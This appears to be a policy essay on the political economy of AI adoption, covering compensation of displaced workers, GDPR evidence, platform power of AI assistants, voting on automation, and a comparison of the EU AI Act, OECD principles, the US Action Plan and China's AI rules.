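| AI productivity | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Total | Tax on complementary wage that keeps the other at 100 | Tax that equalizes incomes |
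|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 333 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 425 | 19% | 47% |

At a productivity of 4, a 25 percent tax raises 50, enough to restore the substitutable worker's income to 100. The complementary worker keeps 150, which is more than before AI. A slightly higher tax would leave both better off. The tax rate needed to prevent losses peaks at this point and then falls, because the complementary wage keeps growing. The rate needed to share the gains equally rises for as long as AI improves.

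Without a tax, one wage halves whenever the other doubles. Collective welfare, measured as in the first section by the sum of the logarithms of the two wages, is the same in every row, even though total income more than doubles. Welfare stays exactly constant because of the simple numbers in the example, but the result illustrates how much the defense can depend on the transfer taking place.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI production. It would charge more and sell less AI, which would slow the fall in substitutable workers' wages but reduce the economy's output. At first, taxing its profits would not raise enough to compensate substitutable workers, so the government would also need to tax complementary workers. Under the table's assumptions, profits cover the loss only once productivity reaches about 5.9. If the government instead capped the price of AI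 at the competitive level and redistributed the gains, all workers could be better off than under the monopoly. Economists who care about efficiency therefore have their own reason to share the AI Now Institute's concern about market power.

The tax rates are probably too optimistic. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, while Kaplow and Shavell's argument allows for taxes that discourage work. The model also leaves out the cost of retraining and any new kinds of jobs AI might create. Its complementary workers partly stand in for other scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure, energy and land, so a real tax could also fall on the owners of those inputs.

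### Compensation that may never arrive

A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test as long as the winners could compensate the losers. Liscow objects that they may never do so. New legislation in the United States can be vetoed at many points, most voters know little about the details of policy, and small groups of winners can organize to keep their gains. Compensation that comes late may also be worth little. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

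Liscow found little evidence on how often governments offset such effects, and that evidence is mixed. After state courts ordered more school funding, which mostly benefited poor families, states had not offset the gain through taxes or other spending even decades later. After court orders on prison spending, states seem to have found the money by cutting programs for people on low incomes. Liscow does not claim to know which outcome is more typical. If effects tend to last, the case for rules that help the poor is stronger, because those gains would last too.

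Whether gains and losses are likely to even out also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a park costs $1 million. Residents of a rich neighborhood would pay $2 million for it, and residents of a poor one would pay $500,000, although both would enjoy it equally. The efficient choice is to build only in the rich neighborhood. Liscow calls such policies rich-biased because they give more to people with higher incomes. Rules about business profits are usually neutral. If a factory's pollution costs a laundromat $10,000 and the factory could prevent it for $5,000, the efficient rule protects the laundromat whether its owner is rich or poor. By the same reasoning, a rule on how one company compensates another for data would probably be neutral, but a city that placed AI tutors wherever parents would pay most would favor the rich.

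Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, replies that such criticism usually overlooks who pays. If the rich neighborhood pays for its own park, it makes little sense to call the policy biased. Choi also notes that on Liscow's definition, equal protection of everyone's property would be rich-biased, because the rich own more. Both are fair objections to the label "rich-biased", but the problem remains when the rich get the park and everyone pays for it, which the Kaldor-Hicks test permits.

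Voters also resist redistribution most when it is done through taxes. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow 2022) argues that Americans judge each area of policy separately. In one experiment, support for giving poor people $2,000 was 29 percentage points higher if they could spend it only on food, housing and health care. In another survey, 80 percent agreed that people deserve to keep the money they earn. The US tax code implicitly values a dollar for someone with an income of $14,000 at 1.5 times a dollar for someone with an income of $179,000. The way people insure themselves against losses implies a much higher ratio, about 13. This comparison assumes that people's choices about their own risks are a guide to how society should treat different people, which many would dispute.

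Liscow proposes redistributing a little in many areas of policy, because the first small departure from efficiency in each area causes little loss. US transportation guidelines, for example, valued an hour saved for bus passengers at $25 and an hour saved for air travelers at $63. Valuing the hours more equally would direct more money to buses without changing taxes. Kaplow and Shavell doubted that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. This objection applies less to AI, because legislators write many of the rules themselves. Voters may also accept a protection for patients or tenants more readily than a tax.

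### Protection that does not depend on consent

Defenders also dispute the claim that laws built around individuals neglect groups. A standard for car brakes protects pedestrians even if they have never read it and could not afford a lawyer. A rule requiring developers to test medical AI before selling it would protect patients who click "agree" without reading the terms. Discrimination law gives each job applicant a right to sue, but courts can consider how a hiring system treats whole groups.

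Some of this protection comes from ignoring efficiency. Rich people will pay more for safety, so a regulator that consistently followed efficiency would value their lives more highly. Liscow notes that the public seems unwilling to accept this. Safety rules that value every life equally already put collective welfare ahead of willingness to pay, regardless of any market rationale in their preambles.

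Product rules work less well when the harm does not come from a defect. A translation system can work perfectly and still halve a translator's wage. Defenders of efficiency-minded rules would address that loss through taxes and transfers. Kasy's insurer can learn to predict disease without making an error or treating any single customer unlawfully. Addressing that problem requires a decision about what companies may infer from data, which safety tests and transfers can't settle.

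### Compliance costs and large firms

Peltzman's point about fixed costs suggests that strict rules may also strengthen the companies that critics most distrust. If audits and legal advice cost 1 million a year, they equal 10 percent of revenue for a company with sales of 10 million, but 0.01 percent for one with sales of 10 billion. Economists could test whether this happens after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

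*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world that depended to different degrees on European customers. Profits at companies exposed to the European market fell by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent. Large technology companies lost relatively little, but profits at small technology companies fell by nearly twice the average decline.

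Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted in advertising. The study is better evidence of a short disruption than of lasting concentration across the whole market.

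The effect on new products looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concludes that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. It estimates that consumers would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run.

None of these figures includes the value of privacy. Suppose a company earns 10 by tracking users who would pay 15 to avoid it. Banning the tracking reduces profits by 10 and raises total welfare by 5, but only the loss appears in the company's accounts. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires counting the 15 as well, so lower profits do not show that the GDPR was inefficient. The benefit is hard to measure because many people do not know what companies collect about them.

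The reply is weaker on market concentration. Privacy gains might justify the losses to small firms, but they are no reason to prefer rules that small firms find hardest to meet. Legislators could keep the protections and reduce paperwork for smaller companies, as long as those handling sensitive data still had to protect it.

### Institutions and the speed of the benefits

The argument about delay assumes that AI rules largely determine how soon the benefits arrive. Kapoor and colleagues think human and organizational change matters more, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

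In November 2026, when Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization called STABL, they contrasted their view with two others. One is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. Many AI chief executives believe this, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology. People who hold the other view treat existing professions and regulations as fixed and demand that AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

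Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, using AI to cut discovery to one year would get the drug to patients three years sooner, and halving the testing time would save another four. They want researchers to ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently. If they are right, loosening AI rules would bring forward less growth than the simple arithmetic of delay suggests, and reforming hospitals and regulators might bring forward more.

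They also want a wider set of defenses against AI's risks, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and think making each model safe cannot be enough. They call resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense. This is mostly a research agenda so far, and they do not estimate how much growth institutional reform would add or how much harm resilience would prevent. Reform would also create losers. Shorter drug trials, for example, would help patients waiting for a treatment but could harm those who took a drug with a fault that a longer trial would have caught.

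## Why adoption might create supporters, and why it might create opponents

Whether governments compensate the people who lose from AI depends partly on who wants adoption to continue. Adoption may create supporters because workers whose pay rises have a reason to keep things as they are, users come to rely on AI services, firms want to protect their investments, and governments come to count on the growth. But it can also create opponents, because people tend to resent a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, and some of those with the most to lose already belong to unions and professions.

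### Raises, investments and growth

Ordinary winners are workers who are neither rich nor displaced and who gain modestly and steadily from new technology. The term comes from *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, a study of British workers by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) studied AI adoption and American presidential elections. Such gains could matter through economic voting, in which people reward or punish the party in office for economic conditions. But a worker who gains and votes this way supports the governing party, which may or may not support AI. Workers may also credit a raise to their employer or their own effort rather than to technology.

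A firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI would lose that investment if a new law banned the system, so it has a reason to lobby against such a law. Culpepper and Thelen report in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that American internet companies' spending on lobbying tripled between 2009 and 2017, to $50 million. But firms that buy AI and firms that sell it want different things. A hospital might welcome a law that made developers pay for their systems' errors, or one that made it easier to change suppliers.

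Politicians may avoid regulating AI even if nobody lobbies them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a "punishing recoil mechanism", in which politicians avoid regulation because they expect the regulated firms to leave or invest less, which would reduce jobs and growth. Pepper Culpepper, interviewed in Kempf's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), said that essentially all growth was happening through American technology companies. If that is even roughly right, governments have a strong reason to be careful about regulating those companies. But relying on them for growth could also turn voters against AI if the investment failed and voters lost their retirement savings.

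Governments can also tie their reputation to AI. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that a party that presides over the spread of AI and hosts technology executives will not convince voters by running against AI.

### Why politicians hesitate to regulate popular platforms

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen think that companies such as Google, Amazon and Uber get some of their political influence from the people who use them, not only from lobbying and politicians' fear of losing investment. These companies are platforms, which connect people with information, sellers or drivers. Once enough people rely on a platform, politicians expect voters to blame them for any inconvenience that regulation causes. A company can have this influence, called platform power, without doing anything to exert it.

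Market power is necessary but not sufficient for customers to side with a company against the state. People depended on U.S. Steel but felt no affection for it. Customers also depend on their electricity company, yet they want the state to check its power. People do love Lego, but they could live without it. Amazon's customers rely on its service and also feel that it has freed them from something worse, so they side with the company.

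A platform can also call on its users. When American cities proposed rules that Uber disliked, the company often added a tab to its app through which riders could object to the city government. This gets around the problem Olson described because, although each rider has little at stake, objecting takes only a tap. The politics site Good Authority, introducing an interview with Thelen, noted that Uber threatened to leave California in 2020 to persuade voters to pass Proposition 22, which would keep its drivers from getting the rights of employees. Most businesses prefer to deal quietly with regulators, but a popular platform may want a public fight because it expects to win.

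Culpepper and Thelen compare users' support for a company to the "permissive consensus" that once let European leaders integrate their countries without much public resistance. Users' support lasts only while they think as consumers and believe that the company is on their side. Culpepper and Thelen expect it to break down if an issue pits users' interests against the company's, or if events lead users to think as citizens concerned about society as a whole.

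Privacy scandals have turned users against companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. European legislators were already drafting the GDPR, and public anger helped strengthen it considerably. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. In a poll soon afterward, 56 percent of Americans named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, compared with 5 percent who named Google. California's legislature then took a sweeping privacy law from draft to passage in a week.

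When Danes thought about Uber as citizens, they still liked cheap rides, but the argument became about who pays for the welfare state. Taxi companies suggested that Uber's prices were low because many of its drivers evaded taxes. The country's largest union paid for comic videos about a character named Poul Uberman, whose colleagues and mother-in-law pointed out that Uber was undermining the services they relied on. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

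To help a company politically, users also have to vote where it is regulated. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities that regulate it, while Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, which helps explain why mayors have been tougher on Airbnb. Popularity also doesn't help much with officials who don't face elections. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India and urged people to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the service in 2016. The Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper works, says that parliaments challenge platforms less than independent regulators do.

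These cases can't easily refute the theory, because anyone who knows that a company lost can say that people must have been thinking as citizens. A better test would measure how people saw the issue before politicians decided it. Some experimental evidence supports the underlying psychology. In Japan, prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9 percent. Culpepper and Thelen call their work primarily conceptual and warn that public anger fades quickly. They expect any lasting check to come from courts and competition authorities.

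### Whether AI assistants have platform power

AI assistants have more than a billion users worldwide, and the market is concentrated. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for about 91 percent of use in 2026, up from about 85 percent a year earlier.

But an episode in early 2026 suggests that no single company can count on its users' loyalty. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. ChatGPT users protested and posted guides for moving to Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store, though it had already been climbing since its Super Bowl advertisements. The QuitGPT campaign claimed that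 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026) notes in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the figure included people who shared messages or signed up on the campaign's website.

These users were acting as citizens, as the theory would predict, and they could leave easily. But the campaign told them to switch to other assistants, including Claude and Gemini, rather than give up AI. The industry may therefore have platform power that individual companies lack. Users might accept a rule that hurt only OpenAI but resist one that made every assistant slower or less useful.

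People may also find it hard to switch AI assistants. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that an assistant serves people better the more it knows about them, which keeps them from switching even if they think they could. Business customers who have built AI models into their own software already complain about the cost of changing suppliers.

Some people are attached to a particular model. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users who were fond of its personality objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers. Regulators may be less responsive to such objections because, unlike OpenAI, they have no subscriptions to lose.

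China provided a test of Culpepper and Thelen's theory in 2026, when new rules on AI companions took effect on July 15 and several companies withdrew companions that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Users helped each other save their conversations and called the restrictions indiscriminate, but they disagreed over whether to blame the government or the companies. Some suspected a company of using the rules as an excuse to push people toward another product. Many wanted longer notice, stronger protection for children and more choice for adults, which would still be regulation. The study does not show that the rules changed, and Culpepper and Thelen expect their theory to apply mainly to representative democracies.

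Platform power would probably protect assistants from a ban more than from safety rules. Culpepper and Thelen accept that users have little reason to oppose a rule that leaves the service as convenient as before. Most people would not notice if a developer had to test a model for longer. People would have even less reason to defend AI systems that others use on them, such as software that screens job applicants or denies insurance claims.

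Public trust is another weakness. In a 2018 survey of Americans, 56 percent wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39 percent wanted the government to do it. Culpepper told Kempf in 2026 that the public wants AI regulated, while elites want to "let it rip". According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), many people fear losing their jobs to AI, but a majority seems optimistic about its overall impact, and answers depend on how the question is framed.

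### People who have jobs and people who have not been hired yet

People who have jobs today can vote, join a union and speak through their employer, while those who can't get a first job because of AI have no workplace to organize in, and the youngest of them can't vote. The people who gain from AI adoption may therefore shape the rules before many of those who lose from it have a say.

This timing claim combines three points. Leicht observes that AI threatens junior roles more than senior ones. Olson explains why people without jobs rarely organize. Gallego and colleagues draw attention to workers who gain modestly.

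A hypothetical company adopts AI and keeps sixty workers, who each gain 500. Five others lose their jobs. Over the following years the company hires ten fewer beginners, and the ten it would have hired end up in worse-paid work.

| | People | Change per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who stay | 60 | +500 | +30,000 |
| Owners | | | +120,000 |
| Displaced workers | 5 | −20,000 | −100,000 |
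| **Total for those there now** | | | **+50,000** |
| Future entrants | 10 | −8,000 | −80,000 |
| **Total with entrants** | | | **−30,000** |

If the workers voted on the plan according to their own gains and losses, it would pass by sixty to five, and the owners' votes would widen the margin.

Some of these groups are more likely to organize than others. Suppose a serious campaign costs 10,000. The owners could pay for one and still be 110,000 ahead, and a displaced worker could pay for one alone if it would save the job. None of the sixty would spend 10,000 to protect 500. Two entrants could afford a campaign together, but they don't yet know that they will be the ones affected. Even later, nobody will tell an applicant that a job would have existed without AI.

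Without the entrants, the plan passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners gain 150,000 and could fully compensate the displaced workers. Including the entrants brings total losses to 180,000, so the plan fails on efficiency alone, even with no extra weight given to the poor. The total would be slightly positive with six entrants and negative with seven. The result also depends on when the losses occur. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a loss of 80,000 seven years from now counts as about 47,000, and the plan passes again.

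The plan would still win, by sixty to fifteen, if the ten entrants also voted. Majority voting counts every vote equally, however much each person has at stake, so leaving the entrants out changes the welfare calculation more than it changes the vote.

Entrants may also have allies among people who already have jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, suggests that parents whose adult children cannot find a first job may respond politically even if their own jobs are secure. If twenty of the sixty workers were parents of the ten entrants and voted in their children's interests, the plan would pass by only forty votes to twenty-five. If the entrants could also vote, it would pass by forty to thirty-five.

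The example assumes that beginners lose, but they could gain if AI created new occupations or made what they buy much cheaper. Counting them would then strengthen the case for adoption.

### Losses, unions and the spread of fear

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, by a factor they estimated in 1992 at about 2.25. At that rate, the five displaced workers' loss of 100,000 would feel like 225,000, well above the 150,000 that the others gain. The factor comes from choices between gambles in an experiment, so it is only a rough guide to how someone feels about a layoff, but it helps explain why a few losers can be more vocal than many winners.

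Some potential losers are also very well organized. Leicht calls them "AI longshoremen", after the dockworkers. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* gives the example of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Safety advocates sought its support for SB 1047, a California AI bill. Having a job today gives people the means to organize against AI as well as for it, which weakens the timing claim. In Denmark, where many consumers belong to unions, organized labor helped turn the public against Uber. Thelen told Good Authority that weak American unions make the alliance between consumers and platforms much harder to break.

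Opposition to AI can form before it has displaced anyone. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, suggests that politics can also shape the technology before people lose their jobs to it, whereas in the conventional account politicians argue about compensation afterward. Parties may propose to train workers or invest in AI, but they may also put conditions on its use, give workers more say over it or slow uses that replace labor.

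People whose jobs are safe can still become afraid. In 1973 Stigler observed that economic downturns change far more votes than the number of people they directly hurt could explain. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes a reason offered by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, which is that people judge the national economy partly by what happens to people like themselves.

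In the hypothetical company, the sixty workers who kept their jobs would see the other five lose theirs. A worker who gains 500 but might lose 20,000 would lose on average if the chance of being next is above 2.5 percent. Nearly 8 percent of the original sixty-five workers would have just lost their jobs, so it would not be unreasonable to fear that the risk is that high. If twenty-eight of the sixty decided the risk was too high, the workers would reject the plan by thirty-three to thirty-two.

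Leicht also thinks anxiety about losing a job usually matters more in politics than actual job loss. Using AI may not produce the same attitude as fearing it. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that those who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs viewed its wider impact more favorably. But in a British sample of about 1,500 workers, those who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political and economic system as "rigged". These are correlations, so it may be that people who already like AI use it more, and that people who already distrust the system expect the worst from it.

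*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* distinguishes this kind of anxiety from a backlash, in which voters demand specific, punitive policies. In May 2026, it reported no such backlash in the United States, although local opposition to data centers was growing. It predicts one if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and voters clearly blame AI. That threshold is based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, though the essay describes the choice of two points as arbitrary. The estimates also come from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank, so nobody knows how voters would react if jobs disappeared during a boom.

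A scandal could mobilize people sooner. Culpepper and Taeku Lee, interviewed in Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), argue that scandals help a large, unorganized public overcome the problem Olson described, because everyone learns of the same wrongdoing at the same time. In their experiments, people who read a real news story about a corporate scandal became more supportive of regulating companies. Stories about individual victims were mostly no more effective than a plain account of what the company had done, although Lee had expected them to work especially well.

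A scandal can change the law quickly. In 2010 a Senate committee published emails in which Goldman Sachs employees disparaged an investment the bank was selling to clients, and Republican resistance to a major financial reform collapsed within days. The effect can also wear off, as it did in 2018 when Congress exempted more banks from parts of that law. Culpepper told Kempf that an AI scandal could be larger than any he and Lee had studied, for example if attackers used AI to shut down hospitals.

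### Rulers who block new technology

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers sometimes block innovations that would make their countries richer, because economic change also makes it easier for rivals to replace them. Rulers can tax the gains from growth only while they hold power, so those who expect to lose it have more reason to block innovation.

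In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers are unlikely to block development if they face strong political competition, because they would lose office if they fell behind, or if they are so secure that change doesn't threaten them. They are most likely to block it when competition is weak but change could still bring them down. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century while those of Britain and Germany did not. Foreign threats make blocking less likely, since a ruler who falls behind may lose a war. If the model applies to AI, rivalry between the United States and China should make both governments reluctant to stop it.

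In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey puts more weight on workers. He argues that European rulers before the Industrial Revolution often sided against machines that replaced labor, because they feared unrest. Britain's government later sided with the manufacturers. It sent troops against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Frey expects resistance to have a better chance today if AI replaces workers and leaves them worse off, because workers can now vote and most of the Luddites could not.

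*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a model by Acemoglu and coauthors in which governments can redistribute the gains from automation, regulate it, or repress the people who object. Automation and repression reinforce each other in that model, so continued adoption does not prove that people support it.

Companies can also block rivals, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. The R Street Institute notes that established AI firms often write the regulations that apply to them.

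### Steering AI toward helping workers

If resistance depends on whether workers share the gains, governments could try to make adoption more popular by changing who benefits. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi examines when AI could pay for broad transfers, and expects it to help many workers before it replaces them. Nayebi argues that steering those early gains toward workers "can build legitimacy" while governments prepare to share the larger profits of automation. Officials would need to track who captures the time that AI saves, whether output targets rise faster than pay, and whether workers can contest decisions made by software. Public agencies could help by buying AI that shortens waits and corrects errors, rather than surveillance tools or unreliable systems, which would create distrust.

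Most of the paper calculates how productive AI would have to become before it could fund a given transfer. In simplified form, the threshold is

γ* = [b / (Θ · (1 − c) · M)]^σ

Here γ* is the productivity of AI on automated tasks, relative to automation before AI, which is set at 1. The variable b is the transfer as a share of GDP. Θ is the share of AI's capital income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and c is the share that goes to operating and compliance costs. M combines the share of tasks that machines can do with other features of the economy, and is about 0.14 using Nayebi's US figures. The exponent σ, set at 0.66, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.

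Nayebi uses two transfers, one of 11 percent of GDP, or roughly $12,000 a year for every adult, and one of 5 percent. Costs take 60 percent of AI's capital income. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, shows how large that income would have to be to fund the transfers.

| Public capture | Transfer, share of GDP | AI productivity needed | AI capital income needed, share of GDP |
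|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (current US) | 11% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 33% | 11% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 14.5% (current US) | 5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 33% | 5% | 1.9 | 38% |

The larger transfer is harder to attain than the productivity figures suggest. At the current capture rate, the government would keep less than 6 cents of each dollar of AI's capital income, so funding the transfer would require that income to be nearly twice the size of the whole economy, which is impossible however capable AI becomes. Even with one-third capture, AI's owners would have to receive most of the national income before taxes. The smaller transfer with higher capture is much more plausible. This strengthens Nayebi's main point that better AI will not produce broad benefits unless governments also claim a larger share of the proceeds.

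In the model, funding transfers can also conflict with competition policy. Monopoly profits are easier to tax than gains that reach the public as lower prices, so breaking up dominant companies could shrink the fund available for transfers. Nayebi does not take this as a reason to favor monopoly, because the calculation omits the harms of concentration.

The claim about legitimacy is an assumption that the model does not test. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that AI companies, at least, could win support by designing a new social contract before the public has asked for one. It argues that lasting settlements come from bargaining between groups with real power, and recommends that the companies instead publish data on job losses and accept obligations that take effect if unemployment rises.

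Steering could also increase support without helping the people missing from the vote. Suppose the owners of the hypothetical company passed 30,000 of their gains to the sixty workers. Each worker would then gain 1,000 and tolerate a 5 percent risk of being next, twice the previous level. The plan would be safer politically, but the ten entrants would still lose 80,000 unless the company also hired and trained beginners.

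## What the main frameworks require, checked against the critique

Whether any framework could help the ten people the hypothetical company never hired depends on what it requires someone to do. Critics such as Ericson and colleagues make four charges that readers can check against the frameworks' wording: AI frameworks rank growth above welfare, the EU AI Act cannot assess risks to groups or to society, protection rests on the individual, and companies face little worse than a fine.

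The comparison includes the EU AI Act, the OECD Principles, the US AI Action Plan and China, which has no single AI law and regulates through several narrower ones.

| | EU AI Act | OECD Principles | US Action Plan | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | A better single market and wider use of trustworthy AI, with high protection of health, safety and rights | Trustworthy AI, inclusive growth and well-being | American leadership in AI, economic strength and national security | Social stability, party values and technological leadership |
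| What is binding | Bans, and duties on companies and public bodies | Nothing a court enforces | Nothing on AI companies | Duties on companies, with wide exemptions for the state |
| Who is protected | People in the EU | Everyone, in general terms | Mostly people covered by older laws | Users, consumers and the political order |
| Who enforces | National authorities and the European Commission | Nobody; governments report progress | The White House and federal agencies | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China |
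| Remedies | Complaints, explanations, withdrawal of a system | None | None of its own | Explanations, refusal of some automated decisions, suspension of a service |

### How the EU Act works

The EU regulates AI systems much as it regulates toys or medical devices. Companies must make a product safe before selling it, and authorities can take it off the market. The *EU AI Act* (2024), archived by AGORA, sets out duties that increase with the risk.

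The original Act banned eight practices. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to manipulate people, or to exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. They may not score people on their social behavior and then treat them badly in unrelated settings, or predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. They also may not build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, or use biometric data to infer someone's race or union membership. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The last ban restricts live face recognition by police in public places. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their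 consent.

High-risk systems, such as software that decides who qualifies for welfare, are legal if developers and users meet a list of duties. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works and declare in writing that it complies. Organizations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears to endanger health, safety or rights. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives August 2026 as the original start date for most of these duties, but the EU has since postponed them.

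Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

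### The OECD, the United States and China

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five values-based principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation.

The US plan groups its tasks under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It calls for removing policies that "unnecessarily" hinder AI development or deployment (quoted in Mark and Morison, 2025, *Governing AI Decision‐Making*). The plan also includes retraining for workers and research on how AI affects jobs. It gives people no new rights against AI companies, so anyone harmed by an automated decision generally has to rely on older laws, such as those on civil rights and credit reporting.

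China's 2021 data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions and refuse some of them. China's rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalized results and require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns the work. Under measures from 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must undergo security assessments and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". In 2025 the government added rules on labeling AI-generated content. Mark and Morison point out that the data protection law has broad exemptions for state agencies, and that Chinese policymakers give little attention to risks from the state's own systems.

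### Whether growth comes before welfare

The verdicts on the four charges vary considerably from text to text.

| Charge | EU AI Act | OECD Principles | US Action Plan | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ranks above welfare | No for the bans, partly for the rest | No | Largely yes, but national power ranks higher still | No, stability ranks first |
| No way to assess group or systemic risk | Wrong, though most economic harm is missing | Mentions risks, requires no assessment | True except for national security | Wrong for public order, true for the state's own systems |
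| Protection rests on the individual | True of remedies, not of duties | Partly | True of the older laws it leaves in place | Partly |
| Penalties are mainly fines | No | Has no penalties | Has no penalties for AI companies | No |

Article 1 of the EU Act gives the critics some support, because it puts the market first and protection in a subordinate clause. Under that article, the Act's purpose is to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and to get more people using trustworthy AI, "while ensuring" that their health, safety and basic rights stay well protected. But lawmakers had little choice. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws so that the single market works better. If the Act had lacked that purpose, opponents could have challenged it in court, whatever its drafters' priorities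 were.

Under the EU AI Act, a company cannot defend a banned practice by showing that it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Efficiency matters more outside the bans. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how much the system benefits individuals and society, alongside the harm, any imbalance of power and whether people can avoid the system. The new use must be at least as risky as those already listed, and the Commission can remove a use only if the overall level of protection stays the same. Developers may leave some risk in place if they judge it acceptable. They can also exempt a listed system that they judge to pose no significant risk, as long as they document and register that decision.

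The market purpose most clearly affects national governments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duties on developers are fully harmonized so that AI products can circulate freely, which would stop a national parliament from adding stricter ones. Countries may still demand more of public bodies that use AI, and the Act lets them keep or pass laws that protect workers better. A government that thinks the EU undervalues welfare can therefore regulate employers much more freely than developers.

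The OECD Principles put growth, well-being and lower inequality into the same principle without ranking them. Several of the recommendations to governments concern investment and innovation, but one is to ensure a fair transition for workers, including social protection for those who lose their jobs. The wording therefore doesn't support the critique that AI governance puts market efficiency ahead of collective welfare. However, the principles offer little guidance when growth and equality conflict, because a government could favor either and claim to be following them.

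The charge fits the US plan best. Mark and Morison report that, under the same administration, the White House budget office revised its AI guidance to federal agencies. The new version drops every reference to an earlier "AI Bill of Rights" and opens with removing barriers to innovation. But growth is not the plan's highest goal, since it also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, which costs American companies sales. A government that cared only about market efficiency would normally let them sell to the highest bidder.

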